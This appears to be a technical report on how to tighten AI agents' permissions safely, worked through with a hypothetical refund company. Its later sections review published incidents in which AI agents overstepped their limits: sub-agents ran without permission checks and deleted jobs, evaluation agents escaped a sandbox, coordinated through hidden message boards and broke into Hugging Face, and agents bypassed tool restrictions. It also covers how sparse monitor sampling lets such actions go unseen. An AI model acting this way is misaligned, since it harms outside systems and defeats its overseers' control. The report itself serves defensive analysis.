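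Suppose the log shows an agent refunding $450 and then sending the customer a confirmation. The new limit would block that refund, and the agent might then ask a supervisor, offer a voucher, or issue five refunds of $90. Replaying the log under the new limit can't show which of these the agent would do, and the replay would approve the confirmation as if the $450 had been refunded.

*AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) works out how much a log can establish about a stricter rule. If the rule wouldn't have blocked anything in a run, the log determines the outcome under that rule. It also does so if a block ends the run, once the company has decided how to count a stopped run. If the agent may continue after a refusal, the log gives only a range of possible outcomes.

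They tested this on 7,200 logged runs of a coding agent in a sandbox. Harm meant that the agent carried out an action the sandbox's policy forbade. Two proposed gates would refuse risky calls and let the agent try something else:

| Share of runs with harm | Gate 1, which first blocked a call in 14% of runs | Gate 2, which did so in 41% |
|---|---|---|
| Range from the log alone | 24.4% to 34.5% | 10.0% to 45.1% |
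| Estimate after rerunning the blocked runs | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Live runs | 28.8% | 16.5% |

The bottom of each range comes from assuming that every refusal ends the run. With a ceiling of 25%, gate 1 would have passed under that assumption, but it proved too harmful in the live runs.

The reruns started from copies of the sandbox saved before each risky step, so only the part after the refusal had to run again. They needed 15% as many agent calls as testing both gates live. The refund company could do something similar with a copy of its payment system and simulated customers, though simulated customers may give up sooner than real ones. Zhao and colleagues used a single family of open models, and in every comparison live harm was slightly higher than the reruns predicted.

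The log also has to record when harm occurred. For a gate that ends the run, Zhao and colleagues could certify a harm rate of at most 6.4% with a full log. When the log didn't record harm step by step, they could only certify a rate of at most 15.9%, because the harm might have come before the stop.

Two other changes can make replay misleading. When Zhao and colleagues told the agent about the gate in its instructions, it abandoned more runs than replay had predicted. Telling agents about a new limit is still sensible, but the company should expect replay to be less accurate. When they replaced the model, the new one reproduced none of 99 logged runs. If a company upgrades its model mid-rollout, its replay results no longer apply, and it can no longer tell whether the new model or the new limit caused a problem.

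### Observe mode

Observe mode logs what the new rule would decide on live calls, and *One Policy, Four Interception Points* describes it as a way to roll out a policy without breaking work. Observe mode also covers new kinds of calls that an old log lacks. But it doesn't enforce the rule's refusals, so it can't show how agents would react to them either.

Observe mode is itself a fail-open window. Each day the $100 limit stays in observe mode, 2,880 refunds above the limit can go out. How much else can go out depends on whether the old rule still blocks calls.

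AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes two settings with the same name. One puts a single rule in observe mode while the others keep blocking, so agents can still refund only up to $500. The other puts the whole policy engine in observe mode, and the gateway then enforces none of the rules, even those marked as active. An administrator who picks this setting by mistake when testing a stricter rule could let an agent refund $2,000 or delete a customer's account.

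To observe a tightening, the company also has to write the new rule as a prohibition, such as "forbid refunds over $100". AWS's engine allows a call if any active rule permits it and none forbids it. Suppose the old rule, "permit refunds up to $500", stays active while the company observes a new one, "permit refunds up to $100". The new rule can never change a decision, because the old rule already permits every refund the new one does. The log would show no blocked refunds, and the company could conclude that the change is harmless. Agents could still refund $450 after the company activated the new rule.

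Established systems have similar modes with different gaps. Kubernetes applies security levels to pods, the groups of containers in which programs run. According to Kubernetes' *Pod Security Admission*, administrators can set three modes separately: "enforce" rejects a pod that breaks the rules, "audit" adds a note to the log, and "warn" shows the user a warning. They can keep enforcing the middle level, "baseline", while auditing and warning at the strictest, "restricted", so the old protection stays in place during the test. Kubernetes' *Enforcing Pod Security Standards* recommends that administrators set the audit and warn modes to the level they eventually want to enforce, and notes that these modes remain useful afterwards.

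SELinux, a Linux security system that limits what each program may do, has a *permissive mode* for the whole machine. In this mode it logs what it would have denied but denies nothing, so the old restrictions stop working too. Red Hat's *SELinux states and modes* doesn't recommend it for production systems. The log can also undercount denials, because SELinux records repeats of the same denial only once in this mode, according to Red Hat's *Changing SELinux to permissive mode*. If the refund company's permission service did the same, one log entry could represent thousands of refunds.

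Websites use a Content Security Policy to set restrictions such as where a page may load scripts from. A site can have the browser enforce one policy and only report violations of a stricter one. The draft standard *Content Security Policy Level 3* describes developers starting with a best guess, watching the reports, and enforcing the policy once they trust it. But MDN's *Content-Security-Policy-Report-Only header* warns that a report-only policy has no effect unless it names a place to send reports. An empty report log can therefore mean either that nothing broke the rules or that nobody was collecting reports. The refund company can tell the difference by sending a test refund of $450 and checking that the log shows the new limit would block it. For the same reason, the company should check the count of incomplete evaluations that AWS publishes.

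Observe mode needs an end date because nothing breaks if a company stays in it. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) quotes Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio, who describes organisations that plan to lock agents down once they understand them better and adds that "that day rarely comes".

### How many clean sessions are enough

AWS suggests activating a rule once the number of decisions it would change stays at zero. That works for a rule that should rarely apply. The refund limit should block 120 refunds an hour, so the company has to count only the refunds the limit would block wrongly.

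Suppose the new limit would wrongly block something in a share *p* of sessions. The probability that *n* independent sessions contain no such case is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that probability falls to 5%:

**(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n**

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. If 600 sessions contain no wrongly blocked refund, the company can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.5%. Two hundred agents running eight-hour sessions around the clock complete 600 sessions a day, so there could still be about three affected sessions a day. If one of the 600 sessions contains a wrongly blocked refund, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, or 0.8%.

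Checking 600 sessions for refunds that the new limit would wrongly block would take 48 hours, because an average session contains 4.8 refunds that the limit would block and each takes a minute to review. The company could instead review 600 randomly chosen refunds from this group in ten hours. If it found no mistakes, at most about 0.5% of blocked refunds would be mistakes, but with an average of 4.8 per session, up to about 2.4% of sessions could contain a mistake.

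The formula also assumes that the sessions are independent and resemble future ones. Six hundred sessions from one Tuesday are weak evidence about the end of the month or the week after Christmas. If only one product's returns cause trouble, and no customer returned that product on Tuesday, a larger sample from the same day wouldn't help much. Staff who know the business can list the rare cases and test them by hand, which is quicker than leaving the old limit in force until those cases occur.

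### Enforcing the rule for some agents

Only enforcement shows how agents react to a refusal. The company could start by enforcing the limit on some of its servers, but retries would undermine this. Suppose 90% of the servers enforce the $100 limit and each attempt reaches a random server. A $450 refund then succeeds with probability 10% on the first attempt. The probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

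**1 − 0.9^k**

With ten attempts, that is about 65%. An agent that treats a refusal as a temporary fault would do the same, even if it isn't trying to evade the rule.

The company could instead apply the new rule agent by agent, with every server checking which group an agent belongs to. All ten attempts by an agent in the enforced group would then fail. If the rule covers 90% of agents, the other 10% can issue 12 of the newly forbidden refunds an hour, compared with about 78 if 90% of servers enforce the rule and agents attempt each refund ten times.

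Most agents make far fewer than ten attempts. In tests of a system that checks agents' calls, *LEANGUARD* (2026) found that a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, made 271 blocked calls for 141 different denied actions, or about 1.9 attempts per action. At that average, random servers would let through at most about 18% of forbidden refunds. *AgentLTL* (2026), which warned models when it blocked a call, found that they repeated the call on the next turn in about 4% of cases for one type of rule and under 1.1% for two others. Retries would therefore probably add only modestly to average exposure, but random servers would fail to stop the agents that do persist.

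The wording of a refusal affects what the agent does next. When the system in *LEANGUARD* explained what was missing, Qwen3.5-2B's attempts fell to 1.4 per denied action. Across all five models, the share of denied actions that the agent later completed properly, for example after getting the customer's confirmation, rose from 5.5% to 9.1%. The refund company's refusal should therefore state the $100 limit and how to request a supervisor's approval.

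Assigning the new rule by agent doesn't stop a customer who opens a new chat after each refusal. If each chat goes to a random agent and 90% of agents enforce the limit, ten chats give the customer the same 65% chance of reaching at least one that doesn't. Where this kind of fraud is likely, the company can assign the rule by customer account instead, so that every agent gives a customer the same answer. Sub-agents should inherit the group of the agent that started them, because otherwise an agent could get around the limit by delegating the refund.

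The company should choose the first 20 agents at random, include some from each kind of work, and compare them with the other 180. Volunteers from the least busy team would make the limit seem less disruptive than it is. Several refunds of just under $100 on one order would suggest that agents are splitting larger refunds. The permission service may also need to handle more calls. In *AgentLTL*'s tests, blocking with a warning added about six tool calls for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and about ten for Gemma-4-26B-A4B.

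### Widening enforcement

A fast rollout might look like this, again with eight-hour sessions. The last column assumes that the limit has not wrongly blocked anything:

| Day | Agents under the new limit | Refunds over $100 that can still go out | Total sessions under enforcement | 95% upper bound on wrongly blocked sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (observe mode) | 0 | 2,880 | 0 | none yet |
| 2 | 20 | 2,592 | 60 | 4.9% |
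| 3 | 100 | 1,440 | 360 | 0.8% |
| 4 | 200 | 0 | 960 | 0.3% |

In total, 6,912 refunds above the new limit can go out, with a face value between about $0.7 million and $3.5 million. If the company instead waited for 600 clean sessions from the first 20 agents, that stage alone would last ten days and allow 25,920 refunds.

Given these numbers, the refund company probably shouldn't stage this change, or should stage it for only a few hours. If a wrongly blocked refund costs $5 in staff time and goodwill, blocking 5% of a day's 2,880 refunds by mistake costs $720. If supervisors would have refused only a tenth of the 2,880, letting them all through costs at least $28,800. The company would do better to replay its logs, write the exceptions it needs, and enforce the limit for everyone, with supervisors ready to approve the rest.

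Introducing a rule in stages is more useful when the newly forbidden calls are mostly harmless and a mistake in the rule would stop important work. Uber's gateway is an example, as is a rule that narrows which customer records an agent may read. But even a few hours of observation would be hard to justify during an active fraud.

Problems can go unnoticed even in a gradual rollout. Uber already deployed policies zone by zone, but found this insufficient because a misconfigured rollback trigger or unusual traffic could let a faulty policy reach every zone. A company tightening its agents' permissions should decide in advance which metric it will use to judge whether to stop the rollout, and who will monitor it.

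### Rolling back or repairing the rule

Suppose the company discovers after full enforcement that the limit blocks its 12 warranty agents, whose contract promises refunds of up to $500. The quickest response is to return the new rule to observe mode. In AWS's service, this is a single change that takes effect within a few seconds, but it also restores the old permission for every agent. If the company needs two hours to fix the rule, a full rollback allows 240 refunds over the new limit, while an exception for only the warranty agents allows about 14.

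According to Red Hat's *Permissive Domains*, SELinux administrators once could not put a single program in permissive mode, so troubleshooting one program sometimes meant making the whole system permissive. Red Hat still advises caution with permissive settings for individual programs because they can compromise security.

A rollback can also stay in effect longer than intended. Suppose the company rolls back at 14:00 and restores the limit at 14:10, but its tokens contain the refund limit and last an hour. With the delays from the earlier worst case (2 minutes for the policy copy, 60 for the token and 5 for a stored decision), a $450 refund could still succeed just before 15:17, so a ten-minute rollback could allow up to 154 refunds. The window ends much sooner if the company waits until the issuer has the restored limit and then revokes the tokens issued since the rollback.

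Some mistakes justify a full rollback. If someone typed $1 instead of $100 as the new limit, nearly every refund would fail, and an exception for nearly everyone would be no narrower than the old rule. Even then, the company should restore the $500 limit rather than switch the whole engine to observe mode.

Automatic rollback is risky when tightening permissions because the new rule is meant to block calls. A trigger based on the number of denials would fire on the first day the rule worked, and repeated attempts would raise the count further. Someone who wanted the old limit back could also force a rollback by flooding the agents with requests for large refunds. A trigger based on completed conversations, or on refunds that a supervisor has marked as wrongly blocked, is harder to manipulate.

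After a repair, the company should check that the stricter setting survives a restart. SELinux has a command that switches a running machine to enforcing mode, but if the configuration file still specifies permissive mode, the machine returns to it at the next reboot. That may be months later, with nobody watching.

### Draining old sessions

Enforcing a rule only for new sessions leaves the old ones running without it. Kubernetes has the same gap. It checks pods at creation, so a pod that was already running when an administrator raised the security level isn't affected until it is replaced.

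If the company can apply the new limit to running sessions at once, it doesn't need to let them keep the old one. Draining is for sessions that would leave something half-finished, such as an order already marked as refunded. It works in four steps:

1. **Deadline.** New conversations go to new sessions, and old sessions get a fixed time to finish. They shouldn't take on new customers.
2. **Checkpoint.** At the deadline, the software around the model pauses each remaining session and saves its conversation, its completed steps and its pending actions. It doesn't save credentials or earlier approvals.
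3. **Re-authorisation.** The session gets new credentials under the $100 limit, and the permission service checks each pending action again. A pending $450 refund goes to a supervisor.
4. **Resumption.** The agent reads the current rules and plans its remaining steps from them.

With eight-hour sessions that started at evenly spread times, a deadline of *T* hours (up to eight) allows the following number of newly forbidden refunds:

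**120 × (T − T²/16)**

That gives 480 refunds if every session runs to its natural end (the same as before), 210 with a two-hour deadline, and about 112 with a one-hour deadline. The count doesn't fall in proportion to the deadline because most sessions are still open in the first hour.

The checkpoint has to include the agent's counters. If the company allows each agent ten refunds a day and a restored session resets the count to zero, an agent could issue twenty. Zhao and colleagues also require their saved runs to restore the agent's context and remaining budgets, because otherwise the continuation isn't comparable to a live one.

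A pending action may also have run already. If a session paused just after sending a refund request to the payment system, the saved record might show no response. The software should look up the refund by its identifier before anything sends the request again.

A permit the agent obtained before the pause shouldn't stay valid afterward. *Faramesh* lets each permit include a validity period. If the action hasn't run by the end of that period, the system must evaluate it again. A policy update can also revoke a permit early, which stops later attempts but doesn't undo a refund that has already gone out.

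The agent should plan again in step 4 because, in the test by Zhang and colleagues, agents that read the current policy before proposing an action almost never broke it. If a customer is in the middle of a conversation, the agent should also explain that a supervisor now has to approve the refund. The customer may have been promised $450 a few minutes earlier, and the company may decide to make an exception to honour such promises.

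### Exceptions that end by themselves

The safest place for an exception's end date is in the rule itself, as in "permit refunds of up to $500 on warranty orders before 18:00 on 31 January". The permission service then checks the date on every call, so the exception ends even if everybody forgets about it. A scheduled job that deletes the exception is less safe, because the exception continues if the job fails. An end date in a spreadsheet is worse still, because somebody has to remember it.

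Credentials issued under the exception have to expire by the time it ends, or an hour-long token issued at 17:59 would extend the exception until 18:59. The issuer can prevent this by setting the token to expire no later than the exception. With 12 agents, the extension would allow only about seven more refunds, but it would matter more with tokens that last 28 hours.

The company should keep logging whether the normal rule would have allowed each call made under an exception. If the warranty agents issue no refunds above $100 for two weeks, they probably no longer need the exception. Kubernetes doesn't provide this information for its own exemptions. Exempt requests skip the audit and warn modes as well as enforcement, so administrators get only a count of them.

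An exception can also cover more than its author intended. Kubernetes users often describe a workload and let a component called a controller create the pods for it. Exempting a controller's account implicitly exempts everyone who can create that kind of workload, according to the Kubernetes documentation. At the refund company, an exception for the worker that pays queued refunds would apply to every agent that can add a refund to the queue.

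Some exceptions will seem unnecessary until they end. A week before an exception's end date, its owner can test whether it is still needed by suspending it for an hour on an ordinary afternoon, while people are at work. If warranty refunds start failing, the owner has a week to arrange something else.

When the last exception has ended, the company can replace the old rule, which permits refunds up to $500, with one that permits refunds up to $100. Until then, only the prohibition on refunds over $100 prevents them, and one change to it would bring back the old limit.

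### Reviewing what happened during the window

The review should cover the time until the last old tokens and exceptions stopped working and no queued refunds could still be paid, which may be well after the company announced full enforcement. It should first establish which refunds went out.

A permission log can't establish this by itself. In observe mode, a logged denial usually means that the call ran. In SELinux, an administrator has to compare two log messages to see that it did. Red Hat's *Denials for Permissive Domains* shows one message that reports the denial and another, about the same operation, that contains "success=yes". A logged "allow" doesn't prove that a refund went out either, as the late decisions in Shaw's fault tests showed.

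The refund company therefore has to match the permission log with the payment system's records. This is easiest if both contain the same identifier for each call. *Faramesh* ties the two together more tightly by having the tool accept only a permit that contains a fingerprint of the exact action. Each combination of records calls for a different response:

| Permission log | Payment system | What the company should do |
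|---|---|---|
| Allowed under the old limit, or denied in observe mode | Paid | Count it, and check it for fraud |
| Allowed | Not paid | Check that the refund isn't still waiting in a queue |
| Denied under enforcement | Paid | Look for a server or route that ignored the decision |
| No record | Paid | Look for a bypass, an outage or a lost log entry |

The last two rows deserve attention first because they may mean the window is still open. Gap markers can account for some of the payments that have no decision.

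Many organisations couldn't make this comparison. Zorz reports a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in which 84% said they could see how their AI systems access data and systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

Next, the company should replace any credentials that agents held or could read during the window. If an old script can still fetch keys from the company's store, it will fetch the new ones too, so staff have to close such routes before they issue new keys. Afterwards they should try the old key and confirm that the payment system rejects it.

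Replacing credentials doesn't remove what agents created with them. An agent with wide permissions may have set up an account, a scheduled job, an e-mail forwarding rule or a copy of customer data, and each of these can keep working under its own permissions, as some real incidents have shown. Staff should list everything the agents' identities created or changed during the window, and have an owner decide whether to keep or delete each item. At the refund company, the list would include refunds scheduled for later dates, voucher codes and changes to customers' card details. Copies are the hardest to find, because a file exported to another system may no longer carry the agent's name.

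Finally, the company can compare the number of refunds with its estimate, which is about 7,000 given the four-day rollout and a one-hour deadline for old sessions. If the payment system shows 9,000, customers or agents probably changed their behaviour during the window, and the extra refunds are the most likely place to find fraud. If it shows 3,000, either demand was low or some refunds were made through a route that the payment records don't cover.

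## Recorded incidents involving AI agents

The incidents AI developers have published rarely follow the refund company's pattern, in which someone lowers a limit and agents keep using the old one. More often, a setting had switched off a check long before the incident, or a new restriction closed one route and left another open. These incidents are only partly comparable, but they give some idea of how long such gaps last in real systems and how people find them.

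### Sub-agents that skipped permission checks

An Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources, and the agent started sub-agents to help. Following old instructions that nobody had revised, it started them with the `--dangerously-skip-permissions` option, so their tool calls ran without permission checks. One sub-agent then deleted many of the jobs scheduled to run on the cluster.

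Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, covers February to July and discusses the incident in section 5.2.5. Neither *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, nor *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, gives the incident's date.

Anthropic didn't log this employee's AI use, and its automated monitoring didn't cover the sub-agents. People found out only because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the sub-agent was trying to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but has no record to confirm this.

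The incident is closest to an exception without an end date. Whoever wrote the instructions presumably had a reason for letting sub-agents skip the checks, and the permission stayed in place after that reason no longer applied. The match is partial because neither commentary mentions a specific time when Anthropic tightened the rule. Sub-agents may have been able to skip the checks for days or for many months.

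At the refund company, the equivalent would be an old template that starts helper agents with permission checks off. Neither lowering the limit to $100 nor speeding up policy updates would affect these helpers, because they never query the permission service. If one agent in 20 passed its refunds to such a helper, six newly forbidden refunds would still go through every hour, indefinitely. The helpers could also issue refunds above the old $500 limit.

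Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the bypass. Its monitoring still doesn't cover all employees or all use of its most sensitive clusters, though thezvi quotes the company as saying it is working on this.

### How much a sampled monitor would catch

Anthropic's monitors check only a sample of much of the traffic, so covering every employee wouldn't mean reviewing every action. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, one monitor reviews 25% of the consequential tool calls made through the company's common coding agents, 0.2% of other internal traffic that involves tools, and about 0.02% of the rest. A second stage filters out false alarms and passes about 50 agent runs a week to researchers.

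The table applies these rates to the refund company. It assumes that the monitor picks calls at random and recognises every forbidden refund it sees:

| Share of calls reviewed | Forbidden refunds seen per hour, out of 120 | Chance of seeing one particular call |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 30 | 1 in 4 |
| 0.2% | 0.24 (one about every four hours) | 1 in 500 |
| 0.02% | 0.024 (one about every 42 hours) | 1 in 5,000 |

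At a 0.2% sampling rate, the monitor would have only about a one-in-six chance of sampling any of the 90 refunds in a 45-minute window. Sampling works well for mistakes that agents repeat all day, but it protects poorly against a single destructive call, such as one that deletes many jobs. Blocking such a call beforehand is much more useful than reviewing it afterwards.

The rates also apply only to traffic that reaches the monitor. There are simple ways to disable monitoring, but Anthropic describes them only in the unredacted version of its report. A staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system in February and March 2026 and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

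### A flag that switched off a safeguard and its log

The August report also discloses a gap of about eleven months in a safeguard against biological weapons. Anthropic uses classifiers, models that screen conversations, to block requests that might help someone make such weapons. From May 2025 until April 2026, these classifiers did not block anything in the traffic from vendors that supply human feedback on Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people, vetted only by the vendors, took part in roughly 133 million exchanges.

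The traffic carried an "internal use" flag, which switched the blocking off. The flag also stopped the system from recording what the classifiers would have flagged, so nothing reached Anthropic's reviewers.

This exception covered far more people than it should have. It is only a comparison for the refund company's problem, because it concerns what a model may tell people, not which tool calls an agent may run. The commentaries also don't describe it as a tightening that took effect late.

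The case is useful because the log was missing. Observe mode counts what a rule would have blocked, but with this flag the count was zero no matter how often people asked for dangerous help. Suppose the refund company gave its warranty agents a flag that lifted the $100 limit and also stopped the log. If someone set the flag for all 200 agents by mistake, the report would show no refunds over the limit, however many the agents issued.

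The company could protect itself by using separate settings for blocking and logging, and by comparing its permission log with the payment records every day. In Anthropic's case, an equivalent comparison would have shown an average gap of about 400,000 exchanges a day.

After finding the gap, Anthropic used another model, Claude Sonnet 5, to search the transcripts it had kept. Excluding deliberate safety tests, the search flagged 62 transcripts, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in them. That is reassuring, but the search could not cover transcripts Anthropic no longer had, and it depended on Sonnet correctly identifying dangerous ones.

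Anthropic also argues that a person would need sustained help over weeks to get meaningfully closer to a biological weapon. Thezvi doubts that this rules out harm from short conversations, because someone stuck on one step might need only one answer. The feedback workers averaged about 2,660 exchanges each, so Anthropic's argument is weaker for them than for a casual visitor. None of this suggests that anyone misused the models.

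The gap had existed for about nine months when Anthropic published the February edition of its *Risk Report* (2026). A company can therefore examine its own risks in detail while one of its main safeguards is off for a large group. According to thezvi, Anthropic's main worry about the gap is that similar mistakes may exist elsewhere.

A smaller incident at the same vendors was contained faster. In April 2026, some contractors exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain an API key, a credential for calling Anthropic's models. The key gave them access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it, but Mythos Preview had been reachable for roughly two weeks. Reporting only the response time would leave out most of the exposure, since 90 minutes is less than 0.5% of two weeks. This too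 is only a loose comparison, because the key was used by people rather than agents, and they had never been entitled to it.

### OpenAI's July 2026 incident

OpenAI tests how well its models can find and exploit security flaws. It runs these tests in isolated containers and leaves out the safeguards used in its public products, so that the results reflect what the models can do. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could download software packages from an internal store running on Artifactory. Many training and test runs used the same login for this store.

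The intended rule was that agents should use the store only for packages. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives this sequence for 2026, with times in UTC:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team sees an agent use the store to exchange messages, and instances of forbidden internet access |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to the store |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to the activity, and on-call staff advise that the test needn't stop |
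| 4 July | The store fails under sustained agent activity |
| 5 July | Responders find the compromise, take the store offline and revoke the agents' credentials |
| 6 July, 01:16 | A rebuilt store with new restrictions comes online |
| 6 July, 12:56 | Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the store fail |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the public internet |
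| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes news of an intrusion |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion and starts containing them |

The agents were looking for solutions to their test tasks. At Hugging Face, they ran code on 41 production servers, gained the equivalent of administrator access to a cluster and downloaded four private code repositories. An unreleased research model did most of this, although GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI reports that its own customers' data was not affected.

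The restrictions of 5 and 6 July blocked the routes that OpenAI knew about, and three failed attempts on 6 July suggest that the restrictions worked. About 35 hours later, agents got out through a separate flaw that neither OpenAI nor the product's developer had known about. A failed attempt on the old route was good evidence that OpenAI had closed it, but didn't show that the store had no other routes.

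None of the three causes of a fail-open window fits this period well. The new restrictions weren't late, nobody had made an exception to them, and the store was working. The closest comparison is the refund company's old script, which pays refunds without going through the gateway, but the company could find that script by looking for it.

The days before 5 July are closer to an exception. On 27 June, staff knew that agents in a test were using the store in unintended ways, and let the test continue. But they don't seem to have understood how much access they were leaving in place. OpenAI says that even on 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for incident response weren't aware of the message board or of what it meant for agents to be communicating.

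### Workloads that were already running

The change to the shared login is the part of the incident most like tightening permissions on deployed agents. In the main text of its report, OpenAI says it removed the login from *new* research workloads. The report's table of events lists its removal from workloads in the container environment, without limiting this to new ones.

Under the first description, an agent that started on 4 July might have kept the login until its run ended, but under the second, the agent would have lost it. OpenAI had also revoked the agents' credentials on 5 July, so any remaining copy of the login probably no longer worked, particularly on a rebuilt store.

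The report doesn't cover whether any workloads kept running through the change, whether OpenAI stopped or restarted them, or whether anyone checked what they could still reach. Cybersecurity evaluations "resumed", which implies that they had stopped, but other research workloads also used the store and may have kept running. OpenAI attributes the later internet access to the separate flaw, so its explanation doesn't depend on an old login having survived. The incident therefore isn't evidence that running sessions kept stale permissions, but it doesn't rule that out.

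### What the first window left behind

Some effects of the agents' access outlasted the access, because revoking a credential doesn't undo what a model has learned while using it. The unreleased model had been trained while agents could exchange messages and reach the internet through the store. On 8 July, agents running that model set up a new message board in the rebuilt store.

On 19 July, agents from a different unreleased model found signing keys and code that earlier agents had stored. They used these to regain administrator access without having to repeat the original break-in.

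On 9 July, the rebuilt store issued access tokens that were valid for a year, although later attempts to turn this into administrator access failed. If a refund agent held a year-long token with a $500 limit, it could issue about 5,260 newly forbidden refunds before the token expired. With the hour-long tokens used earlier, the number would be less than one.

In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. OpenAI later removed the package store from the environment. By 23 July, staff had reported that all workloads using the research model's family were shut down. Although the whole company was involved in the emergency response, the first list of what was running was incomplete, and on 29 July OpenAI found and shut down one more version that had little traffic.

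### How OpenAI noticed, and its new default

OpenAI's alert on 19 July came from unusual activity on its own infrastructure, which agents had attacked separately from Hugging Face. By then, agents had had internet access for more than eleven days, and Hugging Face had already published its disclosure. On 17 July, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion only on 20 July, when credentials in files the agents had stored matched ones Hugging Face had already replaced.

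OpenAI now has automated monitors read the models' reasoning and actions, and the most serious alerts page staff at any hour. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, so an unresolved investigation fails closed. On 27 June, the default had been to continue, and the test kept running while its meaning was unclear.

A rule like this will sometimes stop harmless work. Pausing a test delays a research team by some hours, which is usually a minor loss. Pausing all 200 of the refund company's agents for every unexplained alert would be harder to justify.

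OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company made this estimate after learning exactly what had happened. The alerts in May and June had also reached people, but those people had no rule requiring them to stop the test.

### Tests with deliberate internet access, and other cases

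Between 25 and 28 July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models. It had deliberately removed the normal safeguards and given the agents internet access. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, agents acted against real targets in ten of the runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious one, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project.

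The match is partial because the institute wasn't replacing an old rule with a stricter one. It meant to allow internet access but not attacks on strangers, and it apparently granted the access without a technical limit to prevent such attacks. The refund company's warranty exception avoids this problem by listing what the agents may not do in the meantime.

A short trial can also mislead. If the runs were independent and each had the observed 8% chance of trouble, a trial of ten runs would have had about a 43% chance of finding nothing wrong.

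In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described some less serious behaviour. Claude had exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, and bypassed the limits of a web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal and has notified the agencies.

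The incident in which an agent got around its fetch tool's limits is the closest to this report's subject, because the operator had set a restriction and the agent got the same result another way. But the restriction was incomplete from the start, so a delay or an exception doesn't explain the bypass. A company that restricts one tool can expect the same problem if another tool still allows the forbidden action.

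One of Santos-Grueiro's 17 advisories describes a closer match, an OpenClaw fault in which a queued action ran after the operator had tightened the policy. This is the same kind of delay as the refund company's, though an advisory doesn't establish that anyone lost anything.

None of these agent incidents was caused by a permission service outage. The best evidence for that cause comes from the cloud outages of 2025, which mostly affected ordinary software and its users.

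### What the cases have in common

In the main cases, the sub-agents' calls were never checked, the feedback traffic never faced a blocking classifier, and OpenAI's agents found a way out that the network controls didn't cover. None of these involved a wrong decision by the permission system, and faster policy updates or shorter token lifetimes would have done little about them. The refund company's stale tokens lasted 67 minutes in the worst case, while the classifier gap lasted roughly 7,000 times as long.

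Forgotten flags and unknown routes are likely to leave access open the longest, because they last until somebody finds them, while a delay ends on its own. A company with limited time should probably look for calls that bypass its permission service before it tries to make updates a few minutes faster.

Operators also often learned of the problem through a side effect. Jobs disappeared from Anthropic's cluster, and OpenAI's package store stopped working. If the sub-agent had copied the jobs' data instead of deleting the jobs, it might have gone unnoticed. A $450 refund is just as easy to miss.

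### Why the record is incomplete

Published reports leave out windows that nobody notices. Suppose agents work during 100 fail-open windows, and ten of those windows cause damage that people notice. Companies find nine of the other 90 by searching their logs. The record then contains 19 windows, and more than half of them caused visible damage, although the true share is 10%. A reader who relied on this record would think that windows are much rarer and typically much more harmful than they are.

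The number of incidents a company finds also depends on how thoroughly it searches. OpenAI published its incident on 21 July, and Anthropic began searching its own test records in response, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. Nine days later, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems.

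Anthropic had also missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which went unnoticed for about seven months. According to the company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it found the incident in August, in further transcripts with internet access that it came across while assembling material for METR. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by the scan, and found no other case as severe. This wider search makes it more likely that the count of four is complete for the records it covered. But without OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic might not have started looking, and all four incidents might still be unknown to the public.

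Outside reviewers can't easily fill such gaps. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, although METR states that Anthropic redacted nothing and that the conclusions didn't change. Such a review can find weak arguments, but it is unlikely to find an incident that the company missed.

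Companies also leave out some of what they know. Anthropic redacted an incident in the August report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that Claude, which reviewed the report for Anthropic, considered the incident important and thought the company could publish it in some form. Secrecy can be justified, as when Anthropic withheld the names of organisations in the October report to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. According to thezvi, the disclosures are modestly good news if they cover most of what went wrong, but bad news if they are a small selection.

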